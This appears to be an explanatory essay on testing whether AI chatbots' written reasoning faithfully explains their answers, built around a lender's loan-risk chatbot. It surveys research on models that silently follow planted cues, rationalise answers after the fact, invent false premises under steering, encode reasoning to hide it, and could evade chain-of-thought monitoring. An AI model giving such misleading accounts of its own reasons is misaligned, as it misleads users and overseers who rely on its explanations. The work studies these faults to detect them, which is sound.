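The officer could run the test without special tools. She could ask several times whether company A is more likely to default than company B, and then, in new conversations, whether B is more likely to default than A. If the chatbot mostly said yes to both, she should distrust its reasons for either answer, however sensible they sounded.

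### Whether leaving out the cue makes an explanation false

An explanation that omits the cue may still be accurate in what it does include. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have confused unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. In their planted-cue tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not acknowledge the cue, but many of these passed other tests of whether the written reasoning affected the answer.

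Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of a given number would acknowledge the cue. With a professor's opinion as the cue, this chance came close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 responses, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. They conclude that brevity explains many of the omissions, since the models can mention the cue if they get enough attempts.

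This evidence is weaker than it looks. If a model acknowledges a cue in 10% of its responses, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 independent responses will acknowledge it, even though a user who reads one response will usually see no acknowledgement. The judge's errors also add up across responses. When Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge, a language model, only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

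They reply that if models acknowledged cues at random, the curves should have risen similarly for every kind of cue. They think the type of cue determines whether a model can acknowledge it at all, because the small models' curves stayed nearly flat for answers hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. But a very low rate of acknowledgement would also produce a nearly flat curve.

Their best evidence is that chains of thought written with the cue in the question still made the cued answer more likely after the cue was removed. The reasoning therefore partly influenced the answer, although it did not mention the cue as the source of its conclusion. That counts against calling all of it post-hoc rationalisation.

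On the other side, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of the model's answer. It estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought present them as a way to interpret models, as do 38% of a small sample of those on medical AI. The two sides agree on more than the papers' titles suggest, since Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) takes a middle position and treats incompleteness as one type of unfaithfulness.

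In the memo example, an explanation that cites only cash flow is incomplete if cash flow slightly lowered the chatbot's estimate, and false if it had no effect. Either way, the explanation omits what determined the estimate. The test keeps only answers that the cue appears to have changed, so unless an answer changed by chance, the omitted influence was not minor.

### Easy cues and hard problems

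A model can follow "the answer is D" without writing anything down, so its failure to mention such a cue may reveal little about how it reports harder reasoning. METR tested this with 131 cues, some of which took several steps to solve. One gave the answer as the length of a sentence plus 4,002. The questions were mathematics problems the model had failed in all ten attempts without a cue, and the answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely.

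METR counted an explanation as acceptable if it acknowledged the cue or showed every major step of working it out. Among 21,272 responses where the model could not have used the cue without written reasoning, only three seemed to fail this standard. When METR required an explicit acknowledgement, the models did not reliably acknowledge even complex cues. An explanation may therefore show how a model calculated a number without showing why it did so.

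Another language model, given the problem and the response but not the cue, correctly identified 99.3% of the responses that had used a cue and 96.2% of those that had not. So a chain of thought can reveal that something is wrong even when it leaves out the cause. However, METR had to instruct the models firmly to use the cues, because otherwise they often didn't, and it acknowledges that these instructions may have made the models mention the cues more often.

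Dhoot and Hao found a similar contrast in newer models. Qwen3-32B silently followed complex cues most often, but even it chose the cued answer without disclosing the cue only 5 points more often than it would have with no cue. They note that this could mean either that models disclose difficult reasoning or that they seldom follow cues that take effort. In another experiment, some models could work out a cue without writing anything, but they usually wrote out the steps anyway. Dhoot and Hao warn that this habit might disappear if developers trained models to evade monitoring.

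The objection is a good one if the aim is to catch a model planning something complicated. It is less reassuring in the loan case, because a model can copy 5% from a memo or give way to an alarmed officer without any difficult reasoning. METR itself says that chains of thought may not reveal sycophancy or the use of protected characteristics, such as race, in reviewing a CV, and lenders have to worry about both.

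### What counts as acknowledging the cue

The result can also depend on who or what judges whether an explanation acknowledges the cue. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three methods on the same 10,276 cases from his other study. A search for set phrases gave an acknowledgement rate of 74.4%. Passing the cases with no matching phrase to a panel of three language models raised the rate to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 alone judged every case, the rate was 69.7%.

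The differences were much larger for some cues than for others.

| Cue | Phrase search, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer from a stolen key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Young attributes most of the gap to the difference between mentioning a cue and depending on it. The search accepted any explanation that contained a phrase such as "the professor suggested", while Sonnet judged whether the cue had been a reason for the answer. In 883 of the 2,034 cases with a professor's opinion, the search accepted the explanation and Sonnet rejected it, while the reverse happened in two cases.

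The choice of judge also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the phrase search and panel but seventh under Sonnet. Chua and Evans had found that rewording their judge's instructions shifted all their models' rates by similar amounts, so their comparison of reasoning and ordinary models may be more reliable than the exact percentages. Young's results show that this may not hold for other comparisons. He did not check any of the three methods against human judgements and does not claim that any one is correct.

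A lender that planted the memo in its own test files would have to decide what counts as acknowledging the memo before counting acknowledgements. Suppose the chatbot wrote, "The previous lender's memo gives 5%, and the company's cash flow supports that figure." A phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement. But if the chatbot estimates 8% whenever the memo is missing, the sentence presents the memo as confirming an estimate that the chatbot would not have reached without it.

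## Testing whether written reasoning produces the answer

An experimenter can test whether a chain of thought affects a chatbot's answer by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes too. This is a more direct test than planting a memo, which can show that the chatbot left an influence out of its explanation, but not whether the reasons it gave had any effect.

### Four ways to interfere with the reasoning

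Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four tests of this kind:

- Early answering: cut the reasoning off after a given sentence and ask for the answer straight away.
- Adding mistakes: put an error into one sentence, let the model continue reasoning from there, and ask for the answer.
- Paraphrasing: reword the beginning of the reasoning, let the model continue, and ask for the answer.
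- Filler: replace all the reasoning with rows of dots.

The first two tests check for reasoning written after the model's answer was in effect fixed. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence of reasoning as after six, the last five probably didn't affect the answer. Paraphrasing checks whether the exact wording carries information that a human reader would miss. Filler checks whether the model benefits from the extra computation of producing more text, whatever the text says.

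Lanham's team, most of them at Anthropic, tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each. The middle columns of the table give the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the team cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Changed when cut short | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
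|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The same model relied heavily on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science. Reasoning can also change answers without making them much more accurate. On the logic problems, it raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other set except algebra.

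Dots in place of reasoning did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the content of the reasoning, not from its wording or the extra computation.

Smaller models often relied on their reasoning more. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. In a separate addition test, reasoning changed fewer answers when the model was larger or the sum was easier. These models are long obsolete, but the pattern suggests that a model may depend less on written reasoning as a task becomes easier for it.

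### Changing a debt ratio in the loan case

Suppose the loan file lists debts of $3 million and annual earnings of $1.5 million. The chatbot writes in its chain of thought, "The company's debt is twice its annual earnings. The lender treats anything above four times as high-risk, so the risk of default is about 5%." A tester changes "twice" to "six times", deletes everything after "high-risk", and lets the chatbot continue. If the written ratio determines the answer, the estimate should rise above the lender's 10% limit and the chatbot should refuse the loan.

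If the estimate stays at 5%, the chatbot may have noticed the error and written a correction, which would be sensible. If it carries on without comment, either it took the right ratio from the file or debt never affected the estimate. The tester can distinguish these two cases by also changing the debts in the file to $9 million.

| Debt in the file | Debt in the reasoning | If the written ratio decides | If the file decides | If debt has no effect |
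|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice earnings | Twice earnings | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Twice earnings | Six times earnings | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Six times earnings | Twice earnings | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Six times earnings | Six times earnings | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |

In the fourth column, editing the reasoning has no effect, but the company's debt is still a cause of the decision. The sentence about debt is therefore a true explanation, even though the model didn't need to write it. A tester who only edited the reasoning would wrongly dismiss the explanation. The full test needs a batch of answers for each row.

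Changing a model's written reasoning changed its answer in some experiments but not in others. In one of Lanham's algebra problems, the model had correctly worked out 24% of 30% and chosen 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The forum post *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* describes a 2023 experiment by Gao, in which some GPT models still solved arithmetic word problems after he changed a number in their reasoning by up to three.

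The credit officer usually can't run this test on a commercial chatbot, because she can't edit its hidden reasoning. She could ask for visible reasoning, alter it and paste it into a new conversation, but the model might treat text from a user differently from its own. Kumaran's team found that a model was less likely to keep an answer when told that another model had given it.

### Finding the answer before the reasoning begins

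Another approach is to look inside the model before it writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using five small open-weight models with at most 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible or whether a conclusion followed from some facts.

The researchers used a probe, a simple calculation used to predict something about a model from its activations. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would start reasoning. For a set of 500 training questions, they took the average of the activations that preceded a final "yes" and subtracted the average of those that preceded a final "no". The result, *w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no), is a direction in the space of activations. For each new question, the probe measured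 how closely the activations pointed in that direction.

They scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table averages the results for the five models.

| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1 point |
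| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 0.996 | 0 points |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.91 | 9 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.75 | 10 points |

On the first two tasks, the probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly before the model wrote any reasoning, and the reasoning made little difference to average accuracy. The probe was much less successful on logical deduction, where models probably worked out more of the answer as they wrote. But the sports questions show that an answer can be fairly predictable in advance even when reasoning improves accuracy.

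The probe also seems to have tracked the model's own answer and not just the correct one. Qwen 2.5 7B got 13% of the anachronism questions wrong after reasoning, yet the probe's AUC for it rounded to 1.000. If the probe had detected only the correct answer, those mistakes should have lowered its AUC.

However, activations that predict an answer don't necessarily influence it. They could represent a sentence as implausible without that determining the answer. To test for influence, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a multiple of *w* to its activations as it wrote, to push it towards the opposite answer, a technique called steering. For comparison, they pushed the activations equally hard in random directions at right angles to *w*.

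Steering along *w* often flipped the answer, and did so more often than the random pushes for every model and task. As the random pushes grew stronger, the share of answers they flipped tended to level off at around 50%, the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. The advantage of *w* was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes disturbed them less.

When steering produced a wrong answer, the model still had to write reasoning before it. Sometimes it invented a false premise. One model, steered towards "yes" on a question about Lionel Messi, wrote that he is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion contradicted them. Told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, a model repeated this and then said it was implausible that limes were the cheapest.

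Cox's team had GPT-5 mini classify the steered responses. In a random sample of 200 of them, it found:

- 108 with a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow
- 47 with a false premise and a conclusion that followed from it
- 40 with true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow
- 5 with nothing wrong, which must be mistakes by the judge, since every answer was incorrect

When it classified the same responses again, its labels agreed with the first set 81.5% of the time. The 47 cases are the most worrying for a reader, because only someone who knew the facts could spot the error. A loan explanation of that kind would misstate the company's debts and then reason validly from the misstatement. But steering is an artificial disturbance, so these counts don't show how often models invent premises in ordinary use.

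There is also some doubt about how the steering worked. The researchers steered the model until it had given its final answer, so they may have influenced the word "yes" or "no" directly rather than through the reasoning. They could have tested this by stopping the steering once the reasoning was finished, but they leave that for later work.

They also tested GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. The probe predicted its answers well only on anachronisms, with an AUC above 0.9, and steering had a negligible effect even there. The result suggests that reasoning models depend more on their written reasoning, though it comes from one model and one steering method.

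Larger reasoning models can settle on an answer early too. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mostly required recall, a probe could predict the final answer from the model's activations long before another model could predict it from the text written so far. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions, it cut the text by at most 30%, and the researchers regard more of that reasoning as genuine.

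Probes can also detect the influence of a planted cue. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained them on models that had received a hint towards one option. Before the model wrote anything, the probes could predict whether it would justify the hinted option without mentioning the hint. In principle, someone with access to the loan chatbot's activations could use a similar probe to flag answers about to follow the old memo.

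### Tracing a calculation through the model

A probe can find an answer without showing how the model reached it. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to follow the model's steps using a method called circuit tracing. They identify patterns of activations that correspond to recognisable concepts, then work out how those patterns influence one another and the output. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced.

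The clearest mismatch between the model's explanation and its computation was in simple addition. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum and the other worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

The school method correctly gives 95, but the model didn't use it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of calculating. Nisbett and Wilson proposed much the same about people's explanations of their choices.

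The researchers also examined reasoning that the model wrote before answering. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, they found internal patterns for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64, so the written step matched the computation. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had calculated it, but they found no sign of a calculation. When given a hint about the final answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

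The last case is the most relevant to the officer. If she says she expects a risk of about 12%, the chatbot could start from 12% and find adjustments for debt and cash flow that produce it. She would read the adjustments first and the 12% last, as though the adjustments had led to it.

Changing a traced step and checking whether the answer changes gives stronger evidence than only observing the step. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas internally before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". An explanation that mentioned Texas would therefore have included a step that the answer depended on.

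The method captures only part of the computation, even for short prompts, and some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. The missing cosine calculation is weaker evidence than the two paths for addition, because the calculation could have happened in the part the method didn't capture. Interpreting a prompt of a few dozen words also took the researchers several hours, so a loan file with years of accounts would be far beyond what they could trace.

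### Models trained to justify a given answer

All these tests are hard to validate because nobody knows independently whether a particular piece of reasoning was post hoc. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model to produce post-hoc reasoning so that they could check whether their measures detected it.

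The researchers started with OLMo 3 7B Think, an open-weight reasoning model, and three kinds of puzzle that models of its size can rarely solve without reasoning. One asks for the size of the largest island on a grid. For each kind, they trained the model on 5,000 examples that gave the correct answer in the question, followed by a full derivation, so the derivation wasn't needed to find the answer.

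Their main measure, called necessity, compares two probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives its answer after its original reasoning, and *q* the probability that it gives the same answer when told not to reason. Then

necessity = (log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*).

The score is 0 if the answer is just as likely without the reasoning, and approaches 1 if the answer is almost impossible without it. The measure worked as intended on all three puzzles. As training continued, it increasingly distinguished the post-hoc model from a comparison model trained on ordinary examples.

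The absolute score can mislead, though. If *p* is 0.99 and *q* is 0.9, necessity is about 0.83, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on the reasoning. Yet the model would give the same answer nine times out of ten without reasoning. It is safer to compare scores for the same model before and after training, as Liu's team did.

The known case was also an easy one, because the prompt still contained the correct answer during the test and a model told not to reason could copy it. The experiment therefore shows that the measure detects a model that has been given an answer, as the loan chatbot was in the memo. It is weaker evidence that the measure would detect a model that had silently settled on its own answer.

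Liu and colleagues also trained models with two other faults. One model wrote its reasoning in a code, replacing numbers and key terms with other words, and paraphrasing that reasoning disrupted the model. Another wrote reasoning about a different puzzle before giving the right answer, and swapping in other irrelevant text made relatively little difference to it. These measures were less consistent than the necessity measure. On the island puzzles, for example, the effect of paraphrasing the coded reasoning faded later in training.

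Developers sometimes produce post-hoc reasoning deliberately, because they have good answers to train a model on but no reasoning that leads to them. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), Peng, Chen and colleagues had a model write such reasoning while it could see the answer. They measured how many of the answer's distinctive words appeared in the reasoning, and how much easier each word of the reasoning was to predict when the model could see the answer.

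Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the overlap in words but made the reasoning depend more on the answer by the second measure. Peng and colleagues compare this to how people trying not to think of something have to keep it in mind. Having the model write an abstract outline first, with steps such as "calculate the ratio" but no values, reduced both kinds of dependence.

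The officer might try something similar by asking the chatbot to justify its estimate "without assuming that 5% is right". The reply could show fewer signs of the 5% and still depend on it. Starting a new conversation without the 5% would be more reliable than asking the model to disregard it.

### Changes of mind within the reasoning

A chain of thought sometimes contains a passage such as "Wait, that is wrong", followed by a different approach. This looks like good evidence that the model was working the answer out. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how common such changes are and whether they help. They collected more than a million chains of thought, mostly from small models, on maths problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and used GPT-4o to identify real changes of approach.

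It found such changes in only 6.31% of the chains. Responses from the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, were correct 2.57% of the time when they contained a change and 16.44% of the time when they did not. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because more than 80% of the changes occurred on the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved anyway. The results for maths alone are more informative.

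| Model | Maths responses with a change of approach | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 2.65% | 14% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.50% | 28% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.04% | 28% | 46% |

Some of this gap arises because models change approach more on hard problems. When the researchers compared responses to the same problem, the gap for the smallest model shrank from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing approach caused errors, because a model may be more likely to reconsider when its first attempt is already going badly.

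The figures for larger models and for tasks other than maths are less reliable. For crosswords, one of the paper's tables shows higher accuracy after a change of approach and another shows lower accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, the text gives the rate of such changes as no more than 0.25% of responses, while a table gives 4.96%. The detection method also required explicit words such as "wait", so it would have missed any changes of approach without them.

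Boppana and colleagues report more favourable results. In the two large models they studied, backtracking and moments of apparent insight occurred almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift in the answer the model was heading towards. These passages therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty and not just a stylistic habit.

The two findings are compatible. A model can really change its answer and still be wrong, and a model that keeps changing its answer may be struggling with the problem. If the loan chatbot's reasoning includes "Wait, I have overlooked a loan", the officer has some reason to think the chatbot's estimate was unsettled at that point, but much less reason to think the later estimate is better.

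d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also made the smallest model reconsider, by asking each question again with an added sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". Its accuracy in maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, and the gain was larger where the model had been most uncertain. On crosswords, accuracy rose by less than half a point.

As with challenges from a user, the benefit of a second attempt depends on how often the first answer was wrong. In maths, the second attempt corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and changed about 23% of the right ones to wrong, so accuracy improved only because two-thirds of the first answers were wrong.

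### When the answer depends on the written reasoning

Suppose the chatbot can tell from the accounts that the risk is about 5%, and it still answers 5% after a tester inserts a false debt ratio into its reasoning. A careful analyst who found a wrong figure in her notes would also keep to the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) raises the main objection to tests that damage the reasoning: they may mark a model down for knowing the answer.

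Lanham and colleagues' results fit the objection, since answers depended less on the written reasoning when models were larger or sums were easier. They acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. So if a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is altered, a tester can conclude that the model didn't need that text, but not that the text is false.

The objection doesn't show that the explanation is true either. A capable model could give both answers without writing out any steps, but Claude's reasoning about the square root of 0.64 matched its internal computation, while its account of adding 36 and 59 did not. For questions this easy, the written reasoning is weak evidence in either direction. A tester needs other evidence, such as the results of changing the debts in the loan file or examining the activations.

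Reasoning that a model doesn't need can still change its answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced five models' reasoning about anachronisms with dots, the models changed 2% to 14% of their correct answers. When they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, the models changed 52% to 78%. A test that only deleted the reasoning would have missed this influence.

Written reasoning is most clearly needed when the model fails without it. On the puzzles Liu's team used, another small model, Qwen3-4B, solved 15% to 18% without reasoning and more than 92% with it, so it could hardly have settled its answers before it started writing. Similarly, the models had to write out the steps to use METR's complicated cues.

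A single loan decision can include some work that requires written steps and some that doesn't. To add up next year's repayments on twelve loans with different interest rates, the chatbot would probably have to write out the steps, and an error in one would carry through to the total. It may not need any written steps to get from that total and a few other facts to "about 5%". The written arithmetic could then pass every test of whether the total depends on it, while the paragraph explaining the 5% had no effect on that figure.

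If her software lets her turn reasoning off, the officer can check this by collecting 50 estimates with reasoning and 50 without. If both batches cluster around 5%, the chatbot doesn't need the reasoning to reach that figure, and she can't count the reasoning as evidence of how it did so. If the estimates without reasoning instead range from 2% to 15%, the written steps probably help produce the estimate.

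Even then, something else may have shaped the steps. The old memo could lead the chatbot to write a favourable account of the company's cash flow, which could in turn produce the 5% estimate. Cutting the account short or reversing it would change the estimate, so the reasoning would pass the tests without mentioning the memo.

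## Testing whether stated reasons predict other answers

An explanation that gives the real reasons for an answer should help people predict how the chatbot will answer when the facts change. Researchers call this property simulatability. For example, if a chatbot refused a loan because a large customer was leaving, it should be more willing to lend to the same company when that customer stays. The credit officer can test this in an ordinary chat window, without seeing or editing the chatbot's hidden reasoning.

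### Turning the loan explanation into predictions

Suppose the chatbot explains its refusal like this: "The company is losing a customer that provides 40% of its revenue. Its debts are manageable and did not affect my decision." Before testing the chatbot on altered applications, the officer writes down what this explanation implies. If the departing customer provided only 4% of revenue, the chatbot should usually approve the loan. If the company had half as much debt, the chatbot should still refuse. It should also refuse if the company were in a different town, because the explanation doesn't mention location.

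She then puts each version of the file, with the news included, into 20 new conversations. The table gives two invented sets of results.

| Version of the file | Prediction from the explanation | Refusals if the explanation is true | Refusals if debt is the real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Refuse | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Departing customer provides 4% of revenue | Approve | 3 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
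| Debts halved | Refuse | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Company in a different town | Refuse | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Changing the town shows how much the answers vary when she edits something that should be irrelevant. If the chatbot usually approved even the unchanged file, the facts in it would not explain the original refusal, and she would have to consider chance or the wording of her earlier message.

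Each edit has to leave the file consistent. If the file lists unpaid invoices from the departing customer, she must reduce those too, or the chatbot may react to the contradiction. The explanation also has to be specific. An explanation such as "I considered the company's overall financial position" doesn't predict how any edit would change the answer, so no edit could show it to be false.

### How much explanations improve predictions

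Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this kind of test on a large scale and found the strongest evidence so far in favour of self-explanations. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six of their seven datasets contained records about people and called for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave or whether somebody would accept a bank's offer of a savings product. The seventh contained dilemmas about self-driving cars. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset and used this procedure:

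1. Give the model a record and collect its answer and explanation.
2. Find a similar record in the same dataset that differs in one or two facts.
3. Show a second model, the predictor, the first record and the answer, and have it predict the first model's answer to the new record.
4. Have it predict again, this time with the explanation.
5. Put the new record to the first model and check both predictions.

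They created the pairs of dilemmas separately, by changing the numbers of each kind of person involved.

The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations produced, (*B* − *A*)/(1 − *A*), where *A* is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *B* is its accuracy with it. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is 9.6 of a possible 27.5 points, or a score of 35%. The score is 0 if the explanations didn't help and negative if they made predictions worse.

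| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Score | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 18% | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 36% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

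These accuracies are averages over five predictors. All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to 37%. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, scored highest, so larger models did not reliably give more useful explanations beyond a modest level of ability. In the Qwen 3 models, the short explanations written for users helped predictors more than the raw chains of thought, which were about five times as long. That is encouraging for the officer, who usually sees only the reply.

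Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations also helped people predict a model's behavior. They used older models and yes-or-no questions of general knowledge. When one language model acted as the predictor, explanations written after the answer raised its accuracy by 31.5 percentage points on average, compared with 30.2 for chains of thought. For a stronger predictor, the gains were 15.6 and 14.9 points. An explanation can therefore be informative even if the model wrote it after answering. However, the gains depended on how Hong and Roth altered the questions, and some may have come from predictors guessing when they would otherwise have declined to.

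Mayne and colleagues called an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors who read it wrongly predicted the model's answer to a related question. This happened in about 7% of cases for leading models and up to 15% for the smallest. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It said it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, killing the men.

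The count includes cases where the predictors would also have been wrong without the explanation, so the explanations may not have caused all of these errors. Scores also varied by subject, averaging 43% for diabetes but 6% for the dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30%. A lender therefore can't assume that an average over seven datasets applies to its own loan files.

The models also rated their confidence in each answer. Explanations given with high confidence improved predictions by 11.9 points, and those given with low confidence by 4.5 points, although the confident answers were not correct more often. A high confidence rating may therefore indicate that the explanation describes the model well, but it is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

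### What an explanation adds to common sense

A banker could predict, without reading any explanation, that a chatbot will refuse a loan to a company that is losing its main customer. Mayne and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the predictor's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it. But any sensible explanation might help the predictor, even one written by somebody who knew nothing about the model. Nisbett and Wilson had earlier dealt with the same problem in humans by comparing people's own reports with outsiders' guesses.

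Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 in place of GPT-5. For the GPT-5 models, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across five model families, a model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than other models' explanations, but the other models' explanations still produced roughly nine-tenths of the improvement.

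The advantage is small but consistent. It also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write a chain of thought before answering, so it can't come only from rereading hidden reasoning. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the main reason, while Sonnet emphasised low pay in an entry-level job. In a second record, she had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay and Sonnet that she would leave, as their explanations implied. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

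So self-explanations seem to contain some information that an outsider lacks, but most of their value in these tests came from reasons that another capable model could have supplied. If the officer asked a different chatbot to justify the refusal, she might predict the first chatbot's behaviour almost as well.

Some of the improvement may not depend on the reasons given. Without explanations, the predictors expected too many changes. When an answer had stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. An explanation could have caused some of this drop just by making the first answer look well supported. The two strongest predictors made fewer such errors to begin with and gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

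Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, show how well a predictor can do without explanations. They had language models predict the answers of small text classifiers built for tasks such as inferring a person's occupation from a biography. They chose examples so that the classifier was right half the time, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer to the task would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% without seeing any explanations or previous answers, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

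Explanations added little to this. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation linked words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth" to dentists, and another linked "Professor" and "Faculty" to not being a dentist. The methods that produced these explanations received the same average score.

The predictors in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* were explicitly told to predict another model's behaviour and not to answer the question themselves. Poché and colleagues found that similar instructions generally lowered scores. They recommend including more cases that the model gets wrong, because common sense helps less with those. The officer won't know for years which loan decisions were wrong, but she could focus on files where the chatbot's answer surprised her.

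### Comparing the facts named with the facts that matter

A high prediction score doesn't show which reasons an explanation left out. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) looked for these omissions directly. In one example, they gave GPT-3.5 two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When they swapped only the applicants' genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of runs. Its explanations mentioned age and skills but never gender.

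In the main study, the researchers used a language model to identify the facts in each question and to rewrite the question with one fact changed or removed. They collected 50 answers to each version and measured how far the proportions of answers shifted. The measure is the sum of *q* × ln(*q*/*p*) over all possible answers, where *p* is an answer's share before the edit and *q* is its share afterwards. If an edit to the loan file reduced refusals from 90% to 50%, the measure would be 0.51. If refusals fell only to 85%, it would be 0.01.

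They then counted how often the explanations presented each fact as an influence and correlated these counts with the measured effects. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Questions designed to reveal social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

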